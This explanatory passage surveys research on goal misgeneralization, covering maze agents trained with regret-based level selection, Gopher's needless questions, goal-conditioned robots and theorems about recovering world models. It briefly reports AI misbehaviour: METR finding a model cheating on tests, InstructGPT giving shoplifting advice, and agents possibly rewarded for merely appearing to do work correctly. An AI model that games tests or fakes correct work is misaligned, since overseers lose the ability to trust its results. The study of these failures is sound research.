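Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, measured how often a simpler goal must fail in training for an agent to learn the intended one. They built three mazes in which a mouse gets a reward for reaching cheese or opening chests. In most training levels, a simpler goal worked as well, such as going to the top left corner, where the cheese usually was. They varied the share of levels in which the simpler goal did not work as well, from one in 100,000 to one in ten.

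With ordinary training, the mouse in two of the mazes pursued the simpler goal until about 10% of levels were exceptions. In the third maze, about 1% was enough to change this, so the 2% that worked in CoinRun does not apply generally.

Their explanation is that training gets close to the optimum but seldom reaches it. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and training may stop at any policy whose average return is within ε of the best possible. If exceptions make up at most ε of the levels, a policy that fails all of them but is optimal elsewhere is still within ε of the best, so training may produce it.

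They therefore tried choosing levels by *regret*, the difference between the best possible return and the agent's own. A mouse that always runs to the corner has zero regret when the cheese is there and high regret when it isn't. A second program looks for levels with high regret and trains the agent on them, so the rare levels where the cheese is elsewhere become common in training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if training gets within ε of the lowest possible worst-case regret, the agent's return is also within ε of the best possible on any mixture of levels.

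In practice, the regret-based methods usually needed fewer exceptions. The best one worked in all three mazes even with only one exception in 100,000, but it used a program that calculated the best possible return for every level. With a more realistic estimate of that return, the same method did worse than ordinary training in the maze with chests. The agent rarely reached a high return there by chance, so the method underestimated its regret.

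The approach also assumes that the training program can produce the exceptions and reward the agent correctly in them. When there were no exceptions to begin with, the approach worked only if the program could create them by editing levels.

### Language models

Shah and colleagues also tested Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. They told it to ask for the values of any unknown variables in a sum and give the answer once it knew them all, then showed it ten examples, each with exactly two unknowns. Gopher handled sums with one or three unknowns, but when there were none it asked needless questions. Given 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" Its behaviour was consistent with the goal of asking at least one question before answering, as were all ten examples.

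For models trained on human feedback, it is harder to tell a misgeneralized goal from a faulty reward. InstructGPT, an early model of this kind, gave detailed advice on shoplifting although its developers wanted it to be harmless. Perhaps it had learned to be informative from harmless questions and carried this over to harmful ones. But Shah and colleagues note that the people who rated its answers in training were told to put helpfulness first, in which case the reward favoured such advice. The cheating that METR found in GPT-5.6 Sol is ambiguous in the same way, because tests used in training may have rewarded it.

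*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of how language-model agents fail, argues that human feedback may reward the appearance of correct work, and that over a long task a small difference from the intended goal can affect many actions before anyone notices. The review doesn't test this experimentally. It adds that most of the evidence for models that grade each step of an agent's reasoning comes from mathematics, and doesn't show that they can detect an agent with the wrong goal over a long task.

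Friedl and colleagues describe a case in which even flawless feedback doesn't determine which target a model learns to pursue. An engineer trains a model to judge whether code is correct, using only code that she can judge reliably herself. The model may learn to give the correct answer or the answer she would give, and these differ only for code with faults too subtle for her to find. Friedl and colleagues prove that if training doesn't favor any of the agents that are optimal on her examples over the others, it may produce one that gives her answer. The proof doesn't rule out a method that also examines the model's internals, because such a method would favor some of these agents over others.

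### Does it help to receive the goal as an input?

Unlike the agents in CoinRun and the mazes, which received no target, a goal-conditioned robot receives many different targets during training, so it can't get much reward by always doing the same thing.

Suppose the kitchen has an upper shelf at 1.50 m and a lower one at 1.10 m, and an attempt succeeds if the mug ends up on the requested shelf. In every training kitchen, the upper shelf is blue and the lower one white. The robot could learn any of these four rules:

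- *Height*: put the mug at the requested height.
- *Matching colour*: put it on the blue shelf if the request is 1.50 m and on the white shelf if it is 1.10 m.
- *Always upper*: put it on the upper shelf, whatever the request.
- *Always blue*: put it on the blue shelf, whatever the request.

The table shows how often each rule succeeds in training. Where there are two targets, they are equally common.

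| Training | Height | Matching colour | Always upper | Always blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper shelf only, upper always blue | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Both shelves, upper always blue | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Both shelves, colours swapped in 1% of kitchens | 100% | 99% | 50% | 50% |
| Both shelves, colours random | 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Training on both shelves eliminates the two rules that don't depend on the request, but not the rule of matching colour, because height and colour still vary together. Adding thousands of positions along each shelf wouldn't help, and neither would hindsight relabelling, since every mug that ends up at 1.50 m is also on a blue shelf. Swapping the colours in 1% of kitchens lowers the colour rule's success rate by only one percentage point, a difference that training may be too imprecise to detect.

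A goal of 1.50 m refers to a height only for people who know φ. The network receives the number as a bare input and learns how to use it from the situations in which it occurred. If a robot works from camera images, its network may learn to use a large patch of blue more easily than a height. In another test by Langosco and colleagues, an agent learned to go to a yellow diagonal line and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it had learned more about the colour than about the shape.

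Gopher's instructions were also part of its input and covered sums without unknowns, but the model still followed the pattern in its examples. So a goal that is clear to a human reader doesn't determine how a model will behave.

The stronger argument for a goal input is that it makes testing easier. The experimenters had to build new levels to find out what the CoinRun agent was pursuing, but the owner of a goal-conditioned robot can test it in her own kitchen by typing in another height. If the mug goes to the other shelf, the robot isn't following either of the rules that ignore the request. If she then swaps the colours and repeats the request, a robot that follows height will go to the same shelf as before, while one that follows the matching colour will go to the other. These two tests are enough to tell all four rules apart.

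However, the second test changes the kitchen and not the target, so the goal input doesn't make it any easier. The owner also has to suspect colour before she would think to run it. If the upper shelf is also better lit, she needs a third test, and she won't think of some coincidences.

Changing the target can also show where the robot stops interpreting it correctly. Suppose training covered heights from 0.90 to 1.50 m, and the owner puts up a shelf at 1.90 m. She could request one height after another and record where the robot tries to put the mug. It might aim for the requested height up to 1.50 m, then treat every higher request as 1.50 m. If its arm can reach 1.90 m and it learns to put the mug there after a few practice attempts, this is a misgeneralized goal by Shah and colleagues' definition. If the arm is too short, it is a failure of ability.

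Some agents propose intermediate targets for themselves, so they can also fail by proposing bad ones. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds an estimator that rejects proposed targets it judges the agent can't reach. This should stop a robot from setting off for a shelf that doesn't exist, but it gives no reason to reject the blue shelf, which is easy to reach.

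### What a capable agent must have learned

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model of its environment, meaning an approximation of the transition function. They also give a procedure that recovers this model from the agent's policy, without looking inside the network.

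The procedure gives the agent a choice between two goals and watches which one it goes for. For example, suppose the robot may do either of the following:

- press a green button, then grip the mug 100 times with at most k slips;
- press a red button, then grip it 100 times with more than k slips.

If the mug slips 10% of the time, it will probably slip about 10 times. A capable robot therefore presses red when k is 5 and green when k is 15. The tester tries different values of k, sees the robot switch from red to green at around 10, and infers a slip probability of about 10%.

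The theorem requires the following:

1. There are finitely many states and at least two actions. The transition probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
2. The agent observes the full state, and its policy involves no randomness.
3. For every goal made up of at most n successive subgoals, including choices between such sequences, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

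If P is the true probability of a transition and P̂ the recovered one, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For a slip probability of 0.1, the error is at most 0.042 for a perfect agent with n = 101. For an agent that succeeds only half as often as it could, the limit is 0.06 with n = 101 and 0.006 with n = 10,001. So even an unreliable agent must have an accurate model if it can handle long enough sequences. Rare events are an exception. If an event has a probability of 0.001, the error limit for a perfect agent with n = 101 is about 0.0045, more than four times the probability itself.

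The result doesn't extend to agents whose goals must all be achieved on the next step. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover anything about the transition probabilities from the policy of an optimal agent of this kind.

The first assumption fails in a real kitchen, because a smashed mug stays smashed. The third is also very demanding, but it may matter less in practice. In a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, every trained agent failed completely at some goals, but a simplified version of the procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) covers agents that don't observe the full state.

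The procedure needs the agent's goal as an input, so it can't reveal that goal. Richens and colleagues compare it with two older problems. Planning works out a policy from a model and a goal, inverse reinforcement learning works out a goal from a policy and a model, and their procedure works out a model from a policy and a goal.

Suppose the robot has misread the request and counts firm grips instead of slips. Its model correctly predicts that 90% of grips are firm, so it switches from red to green when k is about 90, and the tester concludes that the mug slips 90% of the time. She would see the same switch from a robot with the right goal and a wrong model. If she counted the slips herself, she would see that something is wrong, but not whether it was the model or the goal.

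This robot would fail most of the tester's requests, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. The third assumption already guarantees that the agent pursues the goals it receives, at least well enough to achieve them, but only in the environment in question. In kitchens where the upper shelf is always blue, a robot that chooses shelves by colour fulfils every request for a shelf as well as one that chooses by height. Both can have the same accurate model of how mugs move, so recovering that model wouldn't show which robot will go to the wrong shelf after the shelves are repainted.

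A better model of the environment can even make the outcome worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that if an agent plans with a biased idea of what is rewarding, a better model helps it plan more competently towards the wrong goal. If the repainted shelves also have new doors, a robot that doesn't understand how the doors work will leave the mug on the counter, while one that does will shut it away on the wrong shelf.
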